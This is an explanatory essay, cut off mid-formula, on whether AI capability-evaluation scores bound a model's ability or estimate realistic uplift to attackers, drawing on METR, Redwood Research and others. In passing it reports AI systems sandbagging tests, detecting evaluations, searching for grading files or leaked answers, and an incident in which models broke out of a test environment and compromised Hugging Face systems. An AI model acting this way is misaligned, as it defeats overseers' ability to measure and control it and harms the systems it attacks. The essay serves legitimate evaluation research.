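# Whether an AI Evaluation Score Is a Lower Bound on Capability or an Estimate of Realistic Uplift

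## What an evaluation score measures, and two ways to read it

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Government institutes run similar tests. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and try to make it succeed, and the score is often the share of tasks it solved. Developers compare that score with a level of danger they have described in advance, then decide what safeguards the model needs or whether to release it.

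People who agree that a score is correct can still disagree about what it means. On the lower-bound reading, a score shows only the least a model can do, because someone with better methods may later get the model to do more. On the realistic-uplift reading, evaluations should estimate how much the model helps real attackers with the skill and money they have.

Both readings start from the fact that an evaluation is an experiment. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) points out that a result describes performance under particular conditions, often on a stand-in for the ability that worries people. She notes, for example, that finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help a user whose own experiment has failed. The conditions also include who operated the model and how hard they tried.

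### How testers get a model to perform

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and a tester, a researcher or an attacker might do it. The easiest method is to change the prompt, the written instruction given to the model. A clearer prompt, or one that tells the model to break the task into steps, can make it succeed where it had failed. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a simple scaffold, the model proposes a computer command, the software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can teach a model to use tools or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

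The remaining factor is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A larger budget allows longer reasoning. Repeated attempts also use computing power, and their effect is easy to underestimate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The gain is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded.

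The British government's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and cites research in which it improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An early experiment by METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how much one model's score can vary. METR ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 computing, research and reasoning tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved 5%. A later version solved 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the most promising of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds published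 by others did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a poorly chosen scaffold can also make a model look less able than it is.

Testers do not always aim for the highest possible score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines the goal of elicitation as measuring capabilities at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. A tester who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use has a reason to choose a scaffold much weaker than the best available.

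### Attackers, thresholds and uplift

A threat actor is a person or group who might misuse a model, and evaluators describe such actors by skill, money, time and access. The AI Security Institute adds that they differ in how well they can elicit a model's capabilities. Some know the techniques, some have the subject knowledge to write a good prompt and judge the answer, and some can pay for the computing. Threat actors range from novices, who have no training in the field, to organisations with specialists and laboratories, or with the resources to remove a model's safety training.

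A capability threshold is a level of capability or uplift at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a typical example in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers try to show either that a model has crossed the threshold (ruling it in) or that it has not (ruling it out).

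That threshold describes what people could do with a model, whereas most tests record what the model does by itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways developers can relate the two. They can show that a new model scores consistently below an older one they have already judged safe. They can test a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique for a novice, and argue that a model that can't supply the skill doesn't remove the bottleneck. Or they can simulate the threat by having novices attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without. Only this last method measures uplift, meaning how much better a given person or group does with the model than with the other resources they have. It is also so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can repeat it for every model.

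### One quantity for the model, another for the person

Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation method e, where a method is the whole bundle of prompt, scaffold, token budget and fine-tuning. Write C(m) for the highest score any method could reach:

C(m) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all methods e

It follows that S(m, e) ≤ C(m) for every method anyone tries. This inequality is the formal core of the lower-bound reading.

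The lower bound holds only for valid scores. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and a score obtained that way can exceed C(m). Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same tasks they use for the reported result, so the guide suggests setting aside 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final run. Scores are also subject to sampling error. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks drawn from a larger pool, the standard error is about five percentage points, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

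"Any method" also needs a limit. With enough further training, an elicitor could build what amounts to a different model, and could get a perfect score by training it on the answers. C(m) is therefore the maximum over some stated range of methods, and nobody observes it directly.

For a threat actor a, uplift is a difference between two chances:

U(a) = P(a succeeds with the model) − P(a succeeds without it)

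An actor working "without it" still has internet search, textbooks and any other AI model within reach, including open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and retrain. So U(a) can fall when another company releases a good free model, even though the model m, and therefore C(m), has not changed. U(a) describes a person using the model, so it can also be negative if the model misleads that person.

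### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They concern one model, one set of 100 tasks, and a group of novices who attempt the tasks at the time of release.

| Who attempts the tasks | Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Plain prompt, at release | 30 |
| Model alone | Developer's best scaffold, at release | 45 |
| Model alone | New scaffold, one year later | 60 |
| Novices (average) | Without the model | 6 |
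| Novices (average) | With the model | 18 |

Novices using the model solve fewer tasks than the model does by itself, possibly because they ask it for advice instead of giving it the whole task, or because they reject correct answers.

### The lower-bound reading

METR's elicitation guidelines, published in March 2024 together with the GPT-4 experiment, give a detailed procedure for this kind of testing. The score is meant to represent the "full capabilities" a model is likely to show after plausible further improvement. METR reasoned that people may modify a model after the test, and that it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve.

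The procedure starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold. Testers then review the model's failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them by how easily someone could fix them. Some are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. Testers repair these wherever they appear, or count the attempt as a success. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Testers make an honest effort to fix these on the practice tasks, but don't correct any that remain in the final test. Tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might hurt performance on another, fall in between, and testers may treat them either way. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks every step until its token budget runs out.

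Even after all this, METR asks for a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold, to allow for better elicitation later. Testers should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They need not claim that none exists, since METR concedes that another team trying a hundred strategies might find a large gain within a week. METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the final score should be the same as it would be without that training. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules and called them informed guesses.

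On the lower-bound reading, a score records the best result that particular testers got with the time and methods they had. Other people will have more time or new techniques to use on the same model. A low score therefore shows only that these testers did not bring out a capability, though a high score can show that the model has it. On this view, anyone who calls a model safe has to address the methods nobody tried.

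In the invented example, the evidence at release supports the claim that C(m) is at least 45, give or take sampling error. The 30 adds nothing to that claim, since a weaker method cannot raise the lower bound. A year later, the new scaffold raises it to 60. The earlier claim was still true, but anyone who had taken 45 for the model's full ability would have underestimated it by at least 15 tasks. A safety margin of twenty tasks would have covered the increase, while ten would have been too few, though nobody could have known this at release. The novices' results matter little here because they show what one group of weak elicitors got out of the model.

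### The realistic-uplift reading

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the harm and works back to the model. Musheno counts a skill, however impressive, as a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno calls the danger significant if more people can reach the harmful outcome as a result, or if they can reach it much faster, more reliably, at larger scale or with less chance of discovery.

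Musheno compares this to a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The ladder is what the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges, so the same explanation could matter to a state with a nuclear industry and be useless to a lone amateur. Evaluators should therefore name the harm and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the model weakens, and record how much the speed, scale or required expertise changes. They should also record which physical constraints and human steps remain, and whether the same skill helps defenders. CSIS recommends tests that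 compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model.

Musheno relates this to the marginal-risk approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools an actor already has. The institute assumes that misuse risk depends on the model, the motives and resources of attackers, and society's defences against them.

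Under the realistic-uplift reading, a score is informative to the extent that it helps predict whether someone trying to cause harm will succeed. The best result anyone might get from a model depends on that person's skill at elicitation as well as on the model. If the people who want to cause harm cannot build the scaffold behind the highest score, or lack the materials for the next step, that score overstates the danger they pose. On this view, evaluators should choose the actors first, then measure how much the model helps them.

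On this reading, the important numbers in the example are 6 and 18. For novices on these tasks, U(a) is 0.18 − 0.06, or 12 percentage points, and they still fail the other 82 tasks. The jump from 45 to 60 matters if novices can get the new scaffold. If its author releases it as a free program with a simple interface, the 18 is out of date and someone has to repeat the trial. The result also doesn't carry over to other actors. An expert who could already solve 70 of the tasks might gain very little, or might gain more than the novices because she can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the novice trial provides no information about which.

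The definition also covers cases that involve hardly any human skill. CSIS discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, carrying out much of the attack on their own. If a person with no chance of success alone only has to start such a model, U(a) is the model's own chance of success in the real setting, and the gap between the two quantities shrinks.

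Much published guidance combines the two readings. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have, but it also tells evaluators to maximise the model's performance and allow for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, then leaving room for techniques that appear after release. A tester following that advice for the invented model would ask which score, 30 or 45, a given attacker could reach at release, and how soon that attacker might have a scaffold like the one that reaches 60.

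## The arguments for each reading

### Success and failure

The case for the lower-bound reading starts from the claim that testers learn more about a model's capability when it passes a test than when it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, make this claim in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They treat a completed task as conclusive evidence that the capability is present. They think testers learn much less from a failure, because better methods might still turn it into a success. They know of no principled way to tell whether anyone has got the best out of a model, and they cite a case in which a new scaffold raised one model's score on a set of software flaws from 5% to 71%.

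Another argument for the lower-bound reading would hold even if scaffolds stopped improving. Language models can learn a skill from material in the prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that lacks only one of the skills needed for a dangerous task might learn it from a manual that a user pastes in. A model that narrowly fails at every skill might improve just enough at each. Testers who see only the failures can't easily predict which models will improve in these ways.

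A pass proves that a model has a capability only if the test never produces false passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers think a model has a 5% chance of having some capability. If the model has it, they would elicit it 90% of the time. If it doesn't, a leaked answer or a scoring bug would still produce a pass 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model has the capability is 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 49%. That chance can rise close to 100% if someone reads the transcript and finds no leak or bug.

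Solving a task once also doesn't show how reliably the model can solve it. If a model succeeds once in 200 independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. That might still be useful to an attacker who can easily check answers, but not to one who gets only a single chance.

Failure is evidence too, and its strength depends on how good the testers are. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let d be the probability that these testers would bring it out if it did. Leaving false passes aside, the probability that the model has the capability even though it failed the test is

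q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose the probability q that a model has an ability is 50% before testing, and d is the chance that testers would elicit the ability if the model had it. A failed test lowers the probability to 33% if d is 50%, to 9% if d is 90%, and to 1% if d is 99%. A failed test can therefore be evidence that the model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart dispute whether anyone knows d, and it is hard to see how anyone could when methods not yet invented might elicit the ability. METR suggests training a model to hide an ability behind a password, which would give an estimate of d, but only for abilities hidden in that way.

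Even a valid pass gives a lower bound only on performance on the test tasks. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but the problems attackers face don't come from that set. Barnett and Thiergart stress that real performance might be much higher, because a test can be too narrow or can rule out approaches that work outside it. Real performance could also be lower, because cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Each exercise has a known solution, and usually nobody is defending the system.

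The inequality S(m, e) ≤ C(m) therefore applies to one set of tasks. Someone who concludes from it that a model can "at least" break into a real company's network also assumes that the tasks resemble the network, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Barnett and Thiergart conclude, more modestly, that safeguards must cover more than the capabilities a model has demonstrated, though nobody can be certain how much more.

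### The attackers who exist

Barnett and Thiergart concede much of the realistic-uplift reading for misuse, where they write that evaluators have to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit, not everything the system could do. They don't extend this concession to AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might use abilities that human testers never found.

When the danger is misuse, then, testers don't need C(m) as long as they outperform the attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, develops this idea. It defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound on how dangerous particular models will be in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors an AI system inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a test task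 that resembles the real one, have someone get the best performance they can from the model on it, and extrapolate from the result to the risk.

Developers can't run their tests with real attackers, so they use a red team, a group of people who play the attackers' part. If the red team is at least as dangerous as the attackers, then the attackers would also fail at whatever it fails to do with the model, so its results set an upper bound on what they could do. Redwood calls this kind of red team a "bounding adversary". Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which it considers larger than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, with each member probably more skilled. Developers can check whether the red team is dangerous enough by comparing the two groups' labour and skill, which is far easier than working out what anyone at all could do with the model.

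A large red team may cover less than its size suggests, because a hundred contractors with similar training may all try the same twenty ideas, and an attacker needs only one idea that they missed. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to find every route to harm that an attacker could exploit, and in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were overlooking important ones. They worry partly about elicitation and partly about the choice of tasks, since a red team that is very good at getting answers out of a model can still miss an attack that nobody asked it to try.

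Red teams have advantages over outsiders that are unrelated to team size. A developer can give them a version of the model without safety training, or let them fine-tune it on the dangerous task, while outsiders have to use the public product. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this access can support the claim that testers are ahead, provided the developer keeps the model's weights (its parameters) secure.

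Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends elicitation effort comparable to what a motivated bad actor would manage. It calls more than that probably too conservative, but leaves open how much effort is right. Safeguards against misuse can block beneficial uses and slow development, so DeepMind wants to apply the heavier ones when the risk justifies these drawbacks. A tester who spends a year on a scaffold that no attacker will build may trigger those safeguards unnecessarily.

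Matching attackers' effort requires an estimate of their resources, and developers don't always give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates AI developers' published safety policies, gave one company 75% on whether its elicitation matches the likely efforts of threat actors. The company had promised to scale its effort to the attackers' resources. The raters wanted to know what resources it assumed they had and how much computing power it would spend on fine-tuning.

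### Whether attackers would use the model

Attackers may not use a model even when it could help them. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who work at Cisco, follow the usual practice of dividing risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A test score identifies the hazard and partly informs the estimate of frequency, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect adoption when a model cuts costs, lets attackers hit many targets at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it enables.

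Lukošiūtė and Swanda's running example is phishing. Models write fluent emails, and researchers had put considerable effort into measuring how convincing they are. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count fell suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that adoption might simply be slow. Counts of attacks would also miss phishing that became more effective without becoming more common. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong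 ability.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worked through a case in which the full assessment found less risk than the scores alone might have suggested. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased requests for small technical help an attacker might want during an operation, and sent them to three models. The models complied with 90 to 99% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the help sped up work and learning a little, did not let attackers expand their operations dramatically, and was of limited use to anyone without technical knowledge.

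The percentages are measurements, but the judgement about adoption is the authors' reasoning, and it concerns models that newer ones have long since overtaken. They said that a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training might change their minds. They also discuss the best objection to their position, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing is valuable as an early warning. They answer that any framework like theirs is incomplete, but researchers with limited time still have to choose what to work on. That is a good reason to rank research projects by likely harm, but a weaker reason to discount a high score, because adoption can change in a week if someone wraps a difficult technique in a simple program.

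Their attention to cost also reveals a limitation in the definition of uplift. If an attacker succeeds exactly as often as before but at a thirtieth of the cost, U(a) is zero, yet the same money pays for thirty times as many attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda quote roughly this cost ratio from METR's 2024 work, for tasks that both people and AI agents could complete. An evaluator who cares about total harm has to count attempts as well as each one's chance of success.

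### One score as two bounds

Under one condition, the same number serves both readings. Let T be the set of methods the testers tried, and B the best score they got. Let A be the set of methods that attacker a will use, and G(a) the best score that the attacker gets from the model on the same tasks:

B = the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in T

G(a) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in A

If T includes every method in A, the testers took their maximum over a set at least as large, so G(a) cannot exceed B. Nor can B exceed C(m), which is the maximum over the whole range of methods. Leaving sampling error aside, it follows that

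G(a) ≤ B ≤ C(m)

The best score found, B, is a lower bound on what the model can do and an upper bound on what an attacker can get from it using only the methods the testers tried. In the invented example, the testers tried a plain prompt and the developer's best scaffold, and B was 45. The model's capability, C(m), is therefore at least 45, and an attacker with only those two methods gets at most 45. The score can be both an underestimate of the model's capability and a worst case for this attacker.

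The testers don't have to copy the attacker's methods exactly. For each method the attacker might use, they only need to have tried one that does at least as well, which is roughly what Redwood asks of a red team. But a method with a higher total can still do worse on some tasks. Suppose the plain prompt solves 30 tasks and the scaffold solves 45, but the scaffold fails on four of those 30. An attacker who needs one of those four will succeed with the plain prompt. To bound what an attacker can do on any particular task, testers should count it as solved if any method solved it, which gives 49 here. Testers also have to match the attacker's number of attempts, since a test that allowed ten tries per task does not cover an attacker who can make a hundred.

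In the simplest case, the upper bound also applies to uplift, because U(a) can't be larger than the attacker's chance of success with the model. If the attacker relies entirely on the model and the test tasks represent the real ones, a best score of 45% means an uplift of at most 45 percentage points.

### Where the upper bound fails

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides which methods outsiders can use. Attackers can write prompts and build scaffolds, but they can't fine-tune the model however they like, and the developer can close their accounts. Those limits disappear once someone publishes or steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that attackers would then be in essentially the same position as the evaluators. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that a determined state could already steal the weights of leading models.

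Redwood Research's comparison between a red team and a lone attacker still partly holds when a model is released for download. The red team can read the same research as the attacker, so it can adopt better scaffolds as they appear and remain the stronger of the two. But it is not stronger than everyone who might download the model, and Redwood doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. Release makes a bigger difference to how the developer can respond if a later test goes badly. The developer can add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

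Well-funded governments raise a different problem, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) examines for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers already write them in aviation and nuclear power. This template is for arguing that a model cannot help attackers much. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until a test can settle each. One is that the model cannot make a person without technical training as effective as a beginner in cybersecurity, and the evidence for this is the model's scores on finding and exploiting software flaws.

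The template also includes the claim that the testers elicited enough, and how much is enough depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated attackers, the template sets a standard close to METR's, which is that testers keep improving their methods until the returns diminish.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which this claim could be false. Some attackers have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so testers who follow the public research would never see them. A state may get more out of fine-tuning because it has data that the testers lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. In these cases, A contains methods that no tester can add to T. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't estimate the difference well either, because governments classify what their own hackers can do. The template addresses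 this with a conservative threshold, low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still be harmless. That works if the unseen gain is smaller than the allowance for it, which testers have little basis for judging.

States also need less help. A state that can already break into most networks has little reason to spend money getting more out of a mediocre model, and Barnett and Thiergart consider the concern less pressing as long as models do not significantly exceed human ability. They expect it to return once a model offers something new or makes the work much cheaper. A model that is worse than a person at each part of the work could still do so if it can automate attacks on a scale that people never could.

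Methods also improve after the test, so A keeps growing after T has stopped. Redwood proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short, unchanging ones and repeating the evaluation for each, so that the safety margin has to cover only the improvement that happens before the next test. In the invented example, the score rose by 15 tasks in a year. If it had risen steadily, testing every three months would have required a margin of about four tasks. But a new scaffold tends to arrive all at once. On the day its author published it, the necessary margin would have been the full 15, however frequent the tests. Frequent testing shortens the time a developer relies on an outdated score, but it doesn't make the jump smaller.

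The last failure involves the attacker's own skill. Suppose a task has two steps, and the model can do only the first while the attacker can do only the second. Each fails every time when working alone, so the model's score is zero. Together they always succeed, so U(a) is 100 percentage points. The model's score therefore doesn't limit how much attackers can gain when they contribute some skill of their own, and only trials with people can show how often the gain exceeds the score.

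Redwood's substitution avoids the problem if the red team does the whole task with the model's help, because the result then includes the human contribution, but not if the red team consists of engineers who build a scaffold and leave the model to work alone. Goemans and colleagues see a use for both kinds of test, since a technically skilled attacker might get better results by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

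The two-step example also weakens part of their template. They advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help there is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That reasoning holds if people with more skill always need more from a model. But an expert might need less, perhaps a single missing step or a faster way to do a tedious one.

### AI systems acting on their own

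The substitution argument works because a better-equipped team can match a human attacker's methods. But a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would draw out its own abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it might be far better at using them than testers are at eliciting them. It might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The relevant ceiling is then C(m) itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* deals with systems that covertly pursue such aims. In it, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for elicitation that brings performance close to the ceiling of a system's capabilities, or for a way to extrapolate to that ceiling from the observed score.

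A developer can test a finished model for misuse and then decide not to release it. But if the model could do harm by itself, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous, so an evaluation before release could come too late.

Redwood thinks testers can sometimes bound a model's own behaviour too, though they need a different argument. A developer might show that the model is not capable enough to plan such a deception, or that its scores follow the pattern of earlier models. A model that hid its ability on only a few tasks would leave odd gaps in its results, and one that underperformed on every task would be working against all the engineers trying to improve it. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can also stop the hiding, provided the model hides its ability on the training examples as well and the training rewards better performance than the model has been showing.

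That second condition fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the best performance. Redwood Research mentions RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to imitate people might make it worse. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about undiscovered attacks, since testers have no examples of them to train a model on.

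Some of Redwood's reassurance is now out of date. When it published the post, it thought models were only just approaching the ability to reason about deceiving a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described a rapid change in a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. He put the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested at 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models, and said that models adjust their responses when they detect a test. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag. Some of the behaviour he described, such as searching for the file that does the grading, would raise a score. That success would be invalid, so awareness of tests can make passes unreliable as well as failures.

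Misuse and autonomy also overlap when an attacker only has to start an agent, because the attacker's methods then include everything the agent tries. Testers can still match the attacker by starting the same agent with the same freedom and budget, as long as it behaves in a test as it would outside one. If it doesn't, testers can't set an upper bound on misuse either.

### Estimating what testers missed

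A lower bound is more useful to someone who knows how far below the truth it probably lies. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this gap mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale, y, where y_t is the true level that AI systems have reached at time t. Each test looks for a particular level of danger. Tests for levels above y_t always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detected. It is usually too low because tests for levels below y_t can miss.

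How much too low depends on r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. For the estimate to come out at or below some value ŷ, every test between that value and y_t must have missed. The probability of this is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from ŷ to y_t

If the rate is a constant k, the chance that the tests miss everything in the top x units of danger is exp(−kx), and the average shortfall settles at 1/k.

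Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10, where the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare a good set of tests with a poor one that has a quarter of its detection rate. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. On average, the good tests detect the crossing of the threshold half a step late, and they almost never miss it. The poor tests are about one and a half steps late when they do detect the crossing, and they miss it just under 10% of the time.

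If the testers run out of money for harder tests, so that the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% with the good tests and 40% with the poor ones. If the threshold itself lies in the range where testing is thin, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Concentrating the effort on high levels of danger leaves the estimate far too low until systems reach those levels, and a government or developer may be unprepared when they do. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

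Their formula can also turn a lower bound into an upper bound. The chance that the shortfall exceeds x is exp(−kx), which drops to 5% when x is about 3/k. If k is 2, the true level is no more than 1.5 units above the estimate in 95% of cases. If k is 0.5, that margin grows to 6 units, more than half the scale. This is in effect a numerical version of METR's safety margin. It would settle much of the argument about failed tests if k were known, but it isn't.

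Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations, including METR's, and found it hard to infer detection rates from them. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. A single capability scale can't represent an AI model that is good at hacking and bad at chemistry. The formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, but a bad scaffold would make many tests miss at once. A smaller error is that the paper calls the bias of the estimate positive, when its own definition, the average estimate minus the true level, makes it negative. Nothing in the mathematical model depends on who is using the AI system, so it formalizes only the lower-bound reading.

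Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argued that the available evaluations were too few and too weak for the decisions people were basing on them. In the online discussion of the post, one reader doubted that any test could show a model to be incapable of something under every technique people might later develop. A reply, apparently from Hobbhahn, agreed and proposed a forecast instead of a guarantee. Testers would choose an attacker, such as a well-motivated actor willing to spend $1 million on improving the model in four years' time, and predict a range for what the model could do in that attacker's hands. If the upper end of the 95% range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model differently.

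This replaces C(m), a maximum over methods that nobody can list, with a maximum over what can be achieved with a stated budget by a stated date. Testers would record how much money, staff time and computing they used, then predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve, with an allowance for better methods. Suppose that on models like the invented one, each tenfold increase in resources had added about five tasks, and each year of new methods about ten. For an attacker with ten times the testers' resources, one year later, the forecast would be 45 + 5 + 10, or 60 tasks. If 95% of past forecasts were within ten tasks of the result, the range would be 50 to 70. Because that range extends above 65, a threshold set at 65 would trigger action, although nobody had yet seen the model score above 45.

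Choosing the budget requires judging which real attackers have a million dollars and would spend it this way. The forecast still covers only the model and leaves out any skill the attacker adds.

The choice of reading also depends on how regular the gains from elicitation are. Another participant in the discussion said that gains might follow a steady curve, so that a new scaffold rarely doubles the performance of a model that people have already tested thoroughly. The participant also said that methods might instead differ so widely that one occasionally makes a model ten times as capable as it had seemed, in which case an honest range would be too wide to rule much out. The participant leaned towards the steady curve, but said that nobody yet knew and that people would have to collect data to find out.

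## Experiments on models: how much a better elicitor adds

### A new scaffold for an old test

Published experiments show both sudden jumps from a new scaffold and gradual gains from a larger token budget. One clear example of a jump involves CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests for language models that Meta released in 2024. In one group of tests, a model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets excess input spill into neighbouring memory. The model had to reply with the input alone and could not write out its reasoning or run the program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded from results like this that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence for the time being.

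Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model work as human researchers do, by forming a hypothesis, testing it and trying again. The model could browse the code, run short scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer worked. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart cite the one-attempt result as a rise from 5% to 71%.

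Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt many times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty, and all the successes were partial. Repetition alone therefore explains little of the gain. The scaffold also needed a model good enough to use it. With twenty attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at first scored only 0.26 with Naptime, using a prompt that never mentioned finding and exploiting a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to do so, its score rose to 0.72, so the first score had understated what the model could do by almost two thirds.

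Naptime is good evidence for the lower-bound reading because a different team got a near-perfect score from a model that had almost completely failed. But Glazunov and Brand did not think the model had become useful to attackers or defenders. They wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before affecting a security researcher's daily work, much of which is deciding where to look in a large system. In the tests, by contrast, every program contained a flaw and the model knew how to reach it. Meta's forecast about disruption may therefore have been right, even though the score behind it was far too low.

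A jump on one test is hard to compare with a jump on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If P(c) is the score of a model trained with compute c, and P⁺(c) is its score with the technique added, the gain g is the number that satisfies

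P(g × c) = P⁺(c)

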